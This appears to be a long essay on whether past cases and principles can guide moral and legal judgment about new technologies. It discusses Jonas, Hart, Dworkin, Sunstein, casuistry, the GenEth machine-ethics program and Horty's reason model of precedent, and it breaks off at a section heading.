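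Modern technology can damage the whole biosphere, often irreversibly. Its effects add up, so each person acts in a world that earlier actions have already changed. Jonas writes of "unprecedented situations, for which the lessons of experience are powerless".

Harm that accumulates is a particular problem for anyone who decides from past cases. An official might license factories along a river one at a time. The first does no visible harm, so its record supports licensing the second, and so on until the fish die after the fortieth. Each factory resembled the one before, and each earlier approval may have been reasonable, but every approval changed the river. If the damage took fifty years to appear, the official would also be relying on cases whose results nobody yet knew.

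Jonas argues that the old principles fail along with the old examples. Under Immanuel Kant's test, a maxim is permissible only if a person could, without contradiction, will that everybody act on it. Jonas sees no contradiction in the thought that humanity might one day end, so Kant's test can't rule out the present generation securing its happiness in ways that prevent later generations from existing. He therefore proposes a new imperative, to act only in ways that leave genuine human life possible in the future.

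Technology can now be applied to people too. People didn't have to decide how long a human life should last when they couldn't extend its upper limit. If biology made death avoidable, births would have to become rarer, and fewer people would come to the world with fresh eyes. Jonas also considers controlling behaviour through electrodes in the brain. Relieving a patient's symptoms is a familiar aim of medicine, but he thinks it could easily lead to relieving society of people it finds difficult. A casuist could arrange these uses in a series that starts from a clear case, but it would be hard to say where to stop.

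Jonas exaggerates how closely earlier morality was confined to the present. People planted oaks that they would never see fully grown, and trustees looked after estates for heirs not yet born. He asks whether nature has become "a human trust", a phrase that draws on such arrangements. These cases offer some guidance on how to look after things for later generations, but they assume that there will be later generations. A trustee has no duty to make sure that any heirs are born, whereas Jonas thinks humanity has a duty to continue. Of all his examples, this duty is the most plausible case of something without a functional equivalent. It is also far from the usual work of an ethics committee. Jonas addresses his new imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, and he grants that the old rules of justice, charity and honesty still hold in everyday dealings.

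### Technologies that disrupt concepts

More recent philosophers have paid closer attention to the concepts people use to describe a situation. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, point out that concepts carry norms. Calling someone a friend, for example, implies something about how to treat them. When a technology makes it unclear whether a concept applies, people can lose the guidance that the concept provided.

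One of three kinds of disruption is a conceptual gap, in which people have no concept that fits the new situation. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, calls the result normative disorientation. For example, ventilators kept patients breathing who had no significant brain activity. These patients seemed dead judging by their brain activity and alive judging by their heartbeat, until doctors adopted the concept of brain death.

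In a conceptual overlap, several concepts fit the same case. A sufficiently sophisticated robot could love its owner if love is a way of behaving, but it might only appear to if love requires certain emotions and intentions. Which concept of love applies could affect whether the robot and its owner may register a partnership.

In a conceptual misalignment, a concept seems to fit but works against people's aims. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, warned of "ever more powerful digital minds". Critics replied that such language attributes agency to AI systems and distracts from the accountability of the companies that build them. This kind of disruption is the hardest for a case-based decider to notice, because a search under the familiar concept still returns plenty of cases.

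A technology can also change how people live without disrupting their concepts. Refrigerators ended daily ice deliveries without making anyone question what it meant to keep food fresh. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, recounts a thought experiment by Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel in which the contraceptive pill arrives and people adopt new sexual norms within a year, without confusion. In their view, moral disruption also requires uncertainty about which values apply or how to apply them. Nickel understands this uncertainty as a lack of sufficient reasons to settle what one's obligations are.

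Lane objects that uncertainty and heated argument are signs of healthy moral inquiry, just as scientists make progress by stubbornly defending rival theories. He thinks deeper disruption occurs when people no longer agree on what would count as applying a concept in the same way as before.

Lane explains this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 now has to work out 57 + 68. Their past sums fit the ordinary rule of addition, which gives 125, but they also fit a strange rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past sums alone can't show which rule the person was following. Lane thinks 125 is right because the community agrees on what counts as continuing correctly. After a disruptive invention, such agreement may be missing. The community then has to establish what counts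 as going on in the same way, and often does so only in retrospect.

If Lane is right, studying the old cases more closely will not reveal the answer, because they do not determine one until people agree on how to continue. His account also counts against the idea that an invention is disruptive in itself, because the same device could cause a crisis in one community and none in another that happened to agree about it. Lane doubts that anyone can predict which will happen. The account has the uncomfortable consequence that any proposal a community eventually accepts counts as having been right all along, even if it treats some people badly. Lane acknowledges an element of moral luck in this.

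### Why a changed concept is worse than a missing case

When a case is missing, people can usually add it. Moor describes the simulator on which operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant trained before the accident. It could produce malfunctions that caused one another, but not simultaneous independent malfunctions like those the operators faced in the accident. Programmers soon added these. The set of exercises had been incomplete, but the existing ones were still as accurate as before.

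A changed concept makes the existing records themselves out of date. Imagine a case base about taking other people's property, compiled before anyone could copy software. Let g mean that someone gained a thing without paying for it, and d that the owner was deprived of it. Every theft in the collection has both g and d, and every honest transaction has neither. Three rules then fit all the records equally well:

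- An act is wrong if g.
- An act is wrong if d.
- An act is wrong only if both g and d.

Copying a program has g without d, so it counts as wrong under the rule based on g but not under the other two. Another thousand ordinary thefts would not help us choose between the rules, because all three would fit those as well. As with motherhood before egg donation, the people who wrote the records had no reason to separate the two features.

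The outdated description can also produce a false match. If the form has a single box for "took property without permission", copying a program looks the same as shoplifting one. Maner quotes a university administrator who called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft", and objects that it matters morally whether the owner loses anything. If the case base stores such a verdict as another theft, the next case of copying will appear to have an even closer precedent.

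A wider search of past cases can sometimes separate the two features. Pirated novels also have g without d, so verdicts on them would be informative. But people won't know to look for such cases until they realise that the two features of "taking" can occur separately.

They also need other concepts to stay fixed while they rewrite the records. One can redescribe thefts in terms of gain and loss because "owner" and "pay" still mean the same thing. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, argue that AI may be unsettling many concepts at once, including person, understanding, responsibility and consent. It can then be hard to tell whether the concepts have changed, or the things they refer to, or the criteria for applying them. A committee that wanted to restate its old verdicts on consent in terms of what a person understood would have trouble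 if "person" and "understood" were also in dispute. The argument is mainly conceptual and does not show how often so many concepts become unsettled at once.

Hopster and Löhr note that people may respond to pressure on a concept by choosing to preserve it, for example by continuing to reserve "love" for relationships between beings with intentions of their own. The old cases about love would then remain usable but wouldn't cover robots. To make this choice, people have to ask what they want to use the concept for, because the old cases can't settle it. In all of them, the lovers both behaved lovingly and had intentions.

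## The view that cases need principles or purposes to reach new situations

When people ask what a concept is for, they look beyond past cases. Some philosophers and lawyers think people have to look beyond them whenever they apply an old case to something new, because nobody can tell from the record alone which features of the old case mattered.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares judges with AI systems, mentions an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is how to behave. The case is clear, but the boy can't tell from it whether he must use his right hand or put the hat under the seat. Most boys would guess correctly because they have some idea why people take their hats off in church. If the boy comes back years later wearing wireless headphones, he will need that idea even more.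 If people remove their hats to show respectful attention, he should take the headphones out too, but if the point is only to uncover the head, he can keep them in.

### Which features of a case matter

Sunstein's *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) divides a legal analogy into five steps. An old case has features x, y and z, and a new one has x, y and perhaps something else, q. The law treats the old case in a certain way. Some principle explains why, and the lawyer concludes that the same principle covers the new case. Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers finding the principle the crucial and hardest step.

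*Legal Reasoning*, a guide to analogy in law, uses the invention of the car as an example. American courts once held manufacturers liable for injuries to strangers if the product was inherently dangerous. Suppose a court has ruled that a train is inherently dangerous and a wagon is not, and must now decide about the car. Cars and trains are both made of metal, but that isn't what makes trains dangerous. If trains are dangerous because they are heavy and fast, the car is like the train. If they are dangerous because they can't steer around a person on the track, the car is more like the wagon. The court needs to know why it ruled that trains are inherently dangerous before it can use the comparison to decide about cars.

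Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, makes a similar criticism of casuistry. He asks how casuists who follow Jonsen's method know which series of cases a new case belongs to. He thinks they can't simply see the answer by what he calls "immaculate perception", and must rely on norms of relevance even if they never state them.

In one of his examples, the director of a nursing home wants to study why residents with Alzheimer's disease, who can't give informed consent, refuse food. The paradigm case of research without consent is the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, in which prisoners died. A casuist would point out that the director only wants to observe and film residents at meals, that their families have agreed, and that an ethics committee oversees the work. These differences might justify the study. But the casuist picked them from countless others, such as the language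 the researchers speak, because of a prior belief that harm and oversight matter and language does not.

The same beliefs also affect which facts people record. Arras describes a hospital patient with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis who kept leaving his isolation room. In a short version of the case, the only question is whether staff may lock him in. A longer version adds that the room was very cold, that the hospital had promised him a telephone and a television and provided neither, and that staff took away his clothes and handcuffed him to the bed. He also refused one drug when staff injected it into muscle, which hurt, but accepted it through a vein. If a case base held only the short version, he would appear unreasonable, and a later committee could not recover the missing facts by comparing his case with others.

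### Dworkin's judge and the missing principle

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known account of how principles extend past decisions. He argued that a judge should look for an interpretation that fits the existing law and justifies it by showing it in its best moral light. His example in *Law's Empire* (1986) is an English case in which a careless driver injured a woman's family while she was at home. She heard the news two hours later, saw them in hospital, learned that one daughter had died, and suffered severe shock. Earlier claimants who won damages for shock had seen the accident or come upon it soon afterwards.

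Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, Hercules, lists principles that might explain the earlier awards. One candidate is that people have a right to compensation for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. It matches the earlier cases, but Hercules discards it because it does not state a principle of justice. Nobody has explained why a mother's rights should depend on where she was standing. Another candidate is a right to compensation for any injury the driver could reasonably have foreseen. Hercules checks the remaining candidates against the rest of the community's law, and if several still fit, he chooses the one that is best as a matter of political morality.

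Suppose the next claimant is a father who saw the accident on a video call. Under the rule about the scene, a court would have to decide whether someone on a video call is at the scene, and the earlier cases would be little help. Under the principle of foreseeability, it would ask whether a careless driver could expect a relative to be watching. This question is easier to investigate, and answering it would let the court give the father a reason for its decision. But another of Dworkin's candidate principles denies compensation where it would place a ruinous burden on drivers. If thousands of people were watching a live broadcast, the two principles might lead to different results, and Hercules would have to choose between them.

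Past cases limit the choice. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) quotes Sunstein's summary of Dworkin's comparison of judging to writing a chain novel, in which each author writes one chapter. An author who inherits a romance can't turn it into science fiction without distorting the earlier chapters.

According to Leiter Reports (2013), Dworkin thought the law already is whatever follows from the best interpretation of past decisions and statutes. On this view, even a very strange invention leaves no gap in the law, and a company may be breaking the law by selling a new device that no court has considered. Hart thought such gaps were real, and that judges have to make a fresh choice where the existing rules give no clear answer.

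### Agreement without a shared theory

Sunstein doubts that judges should do so much philosophy. People in a free society disagree about justice, and a court that had to settle the disagreement first would never decide anything. People can still reach what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, accepting a result and a narrow reason for it while disagreeing about the deeper reasons. Caputo's example is a rule that online services should treat children differently from adults, which people may support without agreeing on why age matters.

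Sunstein also thinks grand principles can be dangerous. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared this with compulsory vaccination, which the court had already allowed. Sunstein blames the very general principle behind the opinion, that the public welfare may require such sacrifices, rather than the use of analogy. Holmes did not test this principle against narrower ones that would explain the vaccination case equally well, such as that the state is entitled to require a minor procedure that stops people infecting one another. This narrower principle would allow vaccination but give no support to sterilisation.

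This is good advice about choosing a principle, but it doesn't remove the need for one. Inventions are particularly likely to disrupt agreements that leave the deeper reasons open. For example, three members of a hospital committee might always have agreed that doctors must keep patients' records secret. One thinks the information belongs to the patient, another wants patients to feel safe confiding in doctors, and the third wants to spare patients embarrassment. The hospital then proposes to train diagnostic software on the records after removing all the names. The first member objects, the third does not, and the second wants to know whether patients would find out. They had agreed until then because their different reasons had led to the same answer in every earlier case.

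They may reach a new agreement about the software, but they can't derive it from the old one. Sunstein accepts that judging similarity requires criteria. He wrote that analogical reasoning depends on "an apparatus that it is unable to produce", and according to Caputo he later granted that some theory is necessary.

In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman (2017) offer another way to avoid an explicit theory, arguing that lawyers first perceive a similarity and that training and experience shape what they perceive. This is plausible for familiar disputes, and it explains how good judges can be better at choosing precedents than at explaining their choices. But nobody has experience with a brand-new device, so an expert's sense of what it resembles comes entirely from older devices.

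### The same dispute in AI alignment

Caputo applies this dispute to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. He compares Dworkin's approach with Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and train a model to prefer answers that fit them. He compares Sunstein's with proposals to guide models by a collection of decided cases. Caputo wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with researchers on one such proposal.

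Caputo's main objection to the case-based approach is that the stored cases do not determine how a model will extend them to new ones. In the version he discusses, experts name features that matter, such as a user's age, and a language model writes variations of each case in which one of those features changes. A model trained on people's verdicts might learn that age matters, but any new case resembles the stored ones in countless other ways, and the developers can't fully predict which of these the model will rely on. He also objects that letting experts choose the features excludes others that different people would have noticed.

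He finds a similar problem with principles. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, gave a model little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. It performed surprisingly well, but the researchers noted that this left the meaning of the phrase up to the model, which probably relied on its training data.

Caputo suggests combining the methods. People would choose principles, a model would generate borderline cases for each one, and people would then decide those cases. If people who chose different principles decided a case the same way, they would have an incompletely theorized agreement. This could help with inventions because a generated case doesn't have to be possible yet. Before anyone could copy software, a model could have generated a case in which a thief takes something but the owner still has it. However, someone, or the model, would first have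 had to think of separating the thief's gain from the owner's loss.

### Learning a principle from cases

GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, is a detailed example of how a principle can come from cases. According to their project's website, Machine Ethics, they find cases on which people agree, identify the relevant duties, derive a principle that balances those duties, and install it in a machine.

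In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) use the example of a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and an ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver alone. In the second, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the car should take control. The ethicist scores each action on three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

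In the first case, taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). GenEth stores only the difference, subtracting the worse action from the better one:

| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Driver drifts for no reason | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The program begins with a principle so general that it ranks all actions as equally good. It then raises the minimum differences the principle requires until the principle accepts both verdicts and rejects their opposites. The symbol Δ stands for how much better one action does than the other on a given duty. After these two cases, an action is preferable if

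Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1).

Roughly, the car should respect the driver's wishes unless overriding them would clearly do more to keep the car in its lane.

Now suppose a driver is going far over the speed limit for no good reason. None of the three duties concerns speed, so leaving this driver alone scores two points better than interfering on autonomy and the same on the other duties, just as it did with the driver who carefully avoided an object. Under the principle, the car should therefore not interfere with the speeding driver either, even though the two cases are not really alike.

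If an ethicist now enters the opposite verdict, GenEth can detect the contradiction, because two cases with identical scores have opposite answers. The ethicist must then add a duty or use a wider range of scores. But without the ethicist's verdict, there would be no contradiction to detect. The Andersons' sequence introduces the duties to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm with the case of a driver speeding to a hospital. The existing principle already implied the right answer, which was to leave the driver alone, so the scores would not have prompted anyone to add these duties.

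When the duties are known, a principle learned from a few cases can still cover many others. Anderson, Anderson and Armen had earlier built MedEthEx, a program for a type of medical dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations of scores. It needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered the rest.

The six driving cases in the GenEth paper work less well when known duties conflict in a new way. Under the final principle, one action is preferable to another if it does better at either staying in lane or preventing imminent harm. Suppose a child runs into the road and the next lane is empty. Swerving is preferable because it prevents harm, but staying in lane and hitting the child is also preferable because it keeps the car in its lane. Since each action is preferable to the other, GenEth ranks them as equal. None of the six cases involved a choice between staying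 in lane and saving a life, because in the one with a pedestrian, the driver could not change lanes. The Andersons acknowledge that their principle is incomplete and expect more cases to refine it.

The test of GenEth used 28 dilemmas from four fields, including driving and medication reminders. Five ethicists each answered all 28, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. A majority agreed with the program on every dilemma. However, the program had already learned from 60 per cent of the dilemmas, and one of the ethicists worked on the project. Without that person, who agreed with the program every time, the figure is 85 per cent. The test is fair evidence that the principles summarise the cases behind them well, but weaker evidence that they extend to unfamiliar ones.

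### Arvan's trilemma

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that any such principle will be too strict if programmers fix the meaning of its terms, too flexible if they let the machine interpret the terms, and unpredictable if the machine learns their meaning from human behaviour.

GenEth's principle is strict. Arvan points out that many people see nothing wrong with driving five miles an hour over the limit, and the Andersons' test questions include a driver who is mildly speeding. If the speeding scores −1 when the car leaves the driver alone and +1 when it takes control, the car should take control under the principle. If taking control scores 0 instead, the two actions tie. The result therefore depends on a small scoring judgement that somebody has to make before applying the principle.

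Arvan also imagines two families who are friends, driving side by side. A distracted driver is about to cause a pile-up that may kill six people, and the only way to prevent it is to steer one family's car into the other's, killing three children. Arvan thinks GenEth would almost certainly steer, but its driving principle would probably produce another tie, because steering into the other car means leaving the lane. He is right, though, that the principle leaves out friendship and the distracted driver's negligence.

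A more flexible machine could take negligence into account, but Arvan fears it might treat distracted drivers as having given up their right to safety and start aiming at them. Learning from people's behaviour is also risky, since people often behave badly. He cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist speech from its users in less than a day.

The trilemma is a good reason not to have principles applied without supervision, but it is a weaker argument against strict interpretation than Arvan suggests. He objects that any fixed reading of a moral principle will have implications that many people reject. Many people will also reject any verdict a hospital committee reaches on a hard case, yet the committee must still decide. Arvan proposes giving machines a human-like concern for possible futures, so that they try to follow the range of interpretations that the moral community has negotiated.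 However, the community may not have begun to negotiate how its principles apply to a new invention.

### Hart's two handicaps

Defenders of casuistry can reply that principles also come from old cases, so they are not an independent source of guidance. GenEth's driving principle, for example, came from six cases and their scores. Arras accepts much of this reply. He calls the principles that emerge from experience "repositories of congealed value judgments". He also thinks that people are more certain that the Nazi experiments were wrong than of any theory that explains why, and that they would reject a theory that justified them. A principle that leads to an appalling conclusion about an invention should therefore lose some authority.

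Principles need as much interpretation as cases do. Most people agree that doctors should act in the best interests of a severely impaired newborn. According to Arras, some understand this as preserving life, some as balancing pleasure against pain, and others as protecting human dignity. These interpretations can require different treatment. Medical technology adds a further difficulty, because people have to describe a new practice before they can apply any principle to it. For example, people disagree about whether doctors who stop feeding a patient through a tube are killing the patient or withdrawing a treatment that no longer helps.

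Hart gave a more general reason why nobody can settle future cases in advance. People who make rules have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, made by people who were thinking of cars and buses. Then someone invents an electric toy car that children can drive. The rule-makers did not know that such toys would exist. Their aim was also indeterminate, because they wanted a quiet park but had never asked how much quiet they would give up for children's pleasure.

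A precedent has the same handicaps. A court that fined a motorist for driving through the park would have known no more about toy cars than the rule's drafters did. Stating the purpose helps with ignorance of fact, since "keep the park quiet" applies to machines that nobody had imagined. It helps much less with indeterminacy of aim, because the purpose itself is unsettled. Adding a rule for interpreting the first rule only postpones the difficulty, since people must interpret the new rule too.

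Two conscientious judges could apply Dworkin's method to the toy car and disagree about the right balance between quiet and play. Dworkin could answer that Hercules would find that balance in the community's deeper principles. Perhaps he would, but Dworkin conceded that real judges rely on their own working conceptions of the law and often weigh one value against another by feel.

### Features that change their moral force

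Moral particularists make a deeper objection. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one setting may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if the borrower finds out that the lender stole it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason to return it to the lender, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one.

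Inventions can provide new settings of this kind. A close likeness is a merit in a painted portrait, but it makes a fabricated video of someone confessing to a crime more harmful. A principle of valuing accurate likenesses would give the wrong answer about the video. GenEth is vulnerable to this problem because it assigns each feature a duty either to maximise it or to minimise it. If a feature is good in one setting and bad in another, an ethicist has to find some further feature that explains the difference.

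Believers in principles usually respond by looking for such a feature. They might say that likeness never mattered in itself and that the constant principle is that we should not deceive people. A particularist can answer that deception is part of the fun at a magic show, and believers in principles can reply that the audience has consented. This exchange may eventually produce a principle that holds everywhere, but each correction comes after people have judged the new case, so the principle did not guide that judgment.

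Particularism doesn't support relying on precedent either. If likeness can have a different moral force in a portrait than in a video, a favourable verdict on the portrait doesn't automatically apply to the video. On Dancy's view, past cases are useful mainly for training people's judgement. Arras, criticising more radical particularists in bioethics, replies that people also need general reasons to justify their judgements to one another. For example, a doctor normally needs an excuse for revealing a patient's secret but not for keeping it. A principle can establish who has to explain themselves even if nobody has listed all its exceptions.

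### What principles add

Principles add most when an invention gives people a new means of doing something whose point they already understand. To make progress with the video call, someone needs to know why courts compensate people for shock, not only where earlier claimants were standing. Principles also let people criticise the case base. Distinguishing a paradigm case leaves its verdict in place, but Dworkin's judge can treat precedents that don't fit an interpretation as mistakes, as long as the interpretation fits most of the important ones.

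Principles and purposes help much less when an invention makes aims conflict for the first time, as the toy car does, or when it introduces a feature that nobody thought to record. More principles will not supply the missing judgement, though they may help people explain a judgement they have already made.

Committees could prepare for this by recording the reasons for their verdicts, including those members disagreed about. If the hospital committee had written down its three reasons for secrecy, its successors would have known what to ask about the diagnostic software. Sunstein might object that asking members to state their deeper reasons could start the quarrels they had avoided. Each member could instead write a separate note that nobody else has to endorse.

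## What formal case-based methods do when nothing stored fits

If a committee records the reason for each verdict, its successors can use models from artificial intelligence and law to prove whether past cases settle a new question. A theory from economics instead scores each available act by the results of past cases. When an invention resembles nothing on record, the legal models leave the question open and the economic theory uses a default score, neither of which gives any information about the invention.

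### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty developed the reason model of precedent, which describes how earlier decisions constrain later ones. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) presents the model for disputes between a plaintiff and a defendant. A situation is a set of factors, each favouring one side. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A stored case records the situation, the verdict and the court's reason, which may leave out some of the factors favouring the winning side.

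Each decision sets a priority, because the court ranks the reason for its decision above all the opposing factors in the case taken together. Later courts may decide as they like, provided that they don't contradict earlier priorities. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, than as making and modifying rules. Both accounts allow the same decisions, since the ranking model permits exactly those that a court could reach by distinguishing precedents under Raz's two conditions.

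Liu and colleagues give an example in which a defendant obtained a trade secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had already disclosed it to outsiders. The court found for the plaintiff because of the deception, and so ranked deception above those two factors together. If a later defendant also used deception, and the only factor in the defendant's favour is that the information was available elsewhere, the court must again find for the plaintiff, because a verdict for the defendant would rank availability above deception.

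The general condition is short. Let S be the set of factors in a precedent, R the reason for its verdict v, and N the set of factors in the new case. Write Opp(S) and Opp(N) for the factors in each that count against v. The precedent forces the verdict v in the new case if

R ⊆ N and Opp(N) ⊆ Opp(S).

A precedent binds the court only if its winning reason is also present in the new case and every opposing factor in the new case was already present in the precedent. If no precedent meets this condition for either side, the court may decide either way.

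It follows that one new factor can free a court from its precedents. Suppose the existing cases would have forced a verdict for the plaintiff, but the new case also contains a factor d that favours the defendant and appears in no precedent. If the court finds for the defendant because of d, it ranks d above the plaintiff's factors. That could contradict the record only if an earlier court had ranked some reason above a set of factors containing d, and no earlier case contained d. The court could also find for the plaintiff, so the question is open, however many precedents favour plaintiffs, as long as none of them contains d.

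A new factor that favors the plaintiff does not free the court to depart from the old verdict, because it only strengthens a case that was already strong enough. An invention therefore frees the court only if it introduces a factor against that verdict or removes the reason for it.

The trade-secrets example has three factors on each side, which makes 64 possible combinations. The first precedent settles the 16 that include deception but not the defendant's third factor, that people could work out the secret by taking the product apart. In a second precedent, the defendant had bribed an employee but won because the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. This settles another 8 and leaves 40 open. If an invention adds a fourth factor in favour of defendants, there are 128 combinations. The two precedents now settle 32 of them, so the settled share falls from three-eighths to a quarter, and no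 combination that contains the new factor is settled for the plaintiff.

### An employer that scans its employees' mail

The same reasoning applies to privacy. Suppose a company runs a courier service between its offices. A manager opens a letter from one employee to another and defends himself by pointing out that the company owns the service. An ethics committee rules against him because he examined another person's private message, and so ranks that reason above the company's ownership of the service.

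Years later the company installs software that scans all its employees' email for confidential designs and blocks any message that contains one. No person reads the messages, and the committee's answer depends on whether its records can include that fact.

| Case | Examines another's message (against) | Owns the carrier (for) | No person reads it (for) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opened letter | Yes | Yes | No | Forbidden |
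| Scanning, with the new factor on record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Scanning, with no word for the new factor | Yes | Yes | Not on the form | Forbidden, by precedent |

In the second row, the employer has a factor on its side that the manager did not have, so the precedent no longer dictates the outcome. In the third row, the scanning looks identical to the opened letter, so the precedent requires the committee to forbid it, even though the match is false. The logic is sound in both rows. The committee may be right to forbid the scanning, but in the third row it does so without considering the main difference between the two cases.

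Someone has to notice the new factor and decide which side it favours. An employee might object that a manager can open only a few letters, whereas the software examines every message in the company. This too is a new factor, and it counts against the employer, but recording it does not restore the old constraint, because the employer still has one factor that no precedent has outweighed. The committee remains free to decide either way.

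This makes it easy to escape a precedent. An employer could say that its scanning takes place at night, and the formal condition would treat "at night" just as it treats "no person reads it". The model has no test of relevance. It starts with a list of already accepted factors, each with a fixed direction, and particularists such as Dancy dispute that factors have fixed directions. If the committee accepts new factors too readily, its precedents will never bind anyone, and if it accepts none, every invention will fall under some old verdict. Campbell and Kumar's test, which changes one feature in an imagined case, could help the committee choose which factors to accept, but the committee would have to use it before applying the model.

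The committee's first decision about the scanning then becomes a precedent. Suppose it permits the scanning and gives as its reason only that no person reads the messages. The next year the company buys a program that reads all the mail and writes the manager a weekly summary of what his staff are worried about. No person reads the messages in this case either. Unless somebody records that a person now learns what is in them, the committee must permit the summaries under its own ruling.

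A committee can limit this risk by giving a fuller reason. If it had permitted the scanning because no person reads the messages and the company owns the carrier, its ruling would bind later committees only where both are true. An outside firm that wanted to scan the same mail could not rely on the ruling. Adding conditions to the reason narrows the precedent, which is sensible in a first ruling on something nobody yet understands well. The fuller reason would not have stopped the weekly summaries, though, since the same company would be producing them.

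### A robot childminder and higher-level factors

Horty and the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto have proposed the reason model as a way of giving moral guidance to machines. Eric Pacuit is also working on the project, according to the seminar report *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023). *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) discusses a robot childminder as one application. The model's appeal is that nobody has to write a complete code of conduct in advance. Parents could decide cases as they come up, and each decision would limit what the robot may do later.

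The robot would have the same problem with missing factors as the committee. Canavotto and Horty's later paper, *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), suggests a partial remedy, arranging factors in levels. Its example involves two parents, Jo and Jack, who respect each other's rulings about their children. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor, and at school she handed in her homework but was inattentive in class. She asks Jo for ice cream. Jo reasons that Emma tidied her room, because she folded her clothes, and therefore behaved at home. Jo also finds that Emma misbehaved at school, because she was inattentive. Jo allows the ice cream, since good behaviour at home matters more to her than bad behaviour at school.

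Then Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream. Max shares none of Emma's basic factors, so if the record shows only that folding clothes outweighed throwing toys and being inattentive, Jack may decide either way. But making a bed also counts as tidying a room, and interrupting a teacher also counts as misbehaving at school. At this higher level, Max behaved at home and misbehaved at school, just as Emma did, so Jack must follow Jo's ruling and give him ice cream.

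This comes close to a formal account of a functional equivalent. Making the bed plays the same role in Max's case as folding clothes did in Emma's, and the verdict carries over even though all the details differ. Comparing cases by higher-level factors can therefore yield a usable precedent when a flat list of factors yields none.

Formal methods can apply an old case to a new feature only if someone has already linked that feature to a higher-level category, and making that link very nearly decides the case. Suppose Max tells a household robot to tidy his room and it does an excellent job. His parents have never said whether this counts as tidying. It does if they wanted a tidy room, but not if they wanted Max to make an effort. Emma's case doesn't show which they wanted, because she folded the clothes herself, which fits both aims. The employer's mail raises the same problem. The old ruling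 covers automatic scanning if someone files it under "reading a message", next to opening an envelope, but not if they file it under "handling a message in transit", next to sorting and weighing.

Higher levels can also show that a precedent doesn't apply when a flat record suggests it does. In another version of the story, Emma folded her clothes, handed in her homework and was inattentive in class. Jo finds that she behaved at home and, because of the homework, also at school, so she gets her ice cream. In a flat record, folding clothes outweighed inattention, so Max, who folded his clothes and was inattentive but handed in no homework, would have to get ice cream too. But Jo never ruled on a child who had misbehaved at school, so under the layered record Jack may refuse.

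Canavotto and Horty call the homework an enabler, a term they take from Dancy. It was not a reason to give Emma ice cream, since the parents expect homework anyway, but it stopped her inattention from counting against her. Inventions can remove enablers that nobody thought to write down. For example, a shopkeeper is allowed to watch customers to prevent theft, and he soon forgets most of what he sees. His forgetting is not a reason to watch people, but it may have made the watching acceptable. A camera with a permanent archive serves the same purpose without the forgetting. If the records mention only the purpose, the old permission will seem to cover the camera.

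Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on AI and law, objects that intermediate factors have no legal standing. The issues a court must resolve appear in legislation or leading cases, but he thinks the people who build the computer models create the levels in between. There is no suggestion that judges use or would recognise them. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of the areas of law he has studied. They reply that precedents about basic factors also depend on agreement, and that in ordinary life people often agree about intermediate factors. For example, hardly anyone would deny that making a bed is part of tidying a room.

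Their reply works for beds, but people are least likely to agree on the link it needs when the case involves an invention, because the dispute is about whether scanning counts as reading. Higher-level factors are most useful for new variations on things people already know how to classify.

People also have to get all these factors and links into a machine. WWTF's *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023*, a list of research grants, notes that writing them out by hand can be impractical and that a system that learns them from data may learn something else. It describes a project led by Horty and two colleagues that combines large language models with logic and legal reasoning. Given the case of the scanning software, a language model might well suggest "no person reads it" as a factor, but people would still have to decide whether it belongs in the record.

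### Systems that must always give an answer

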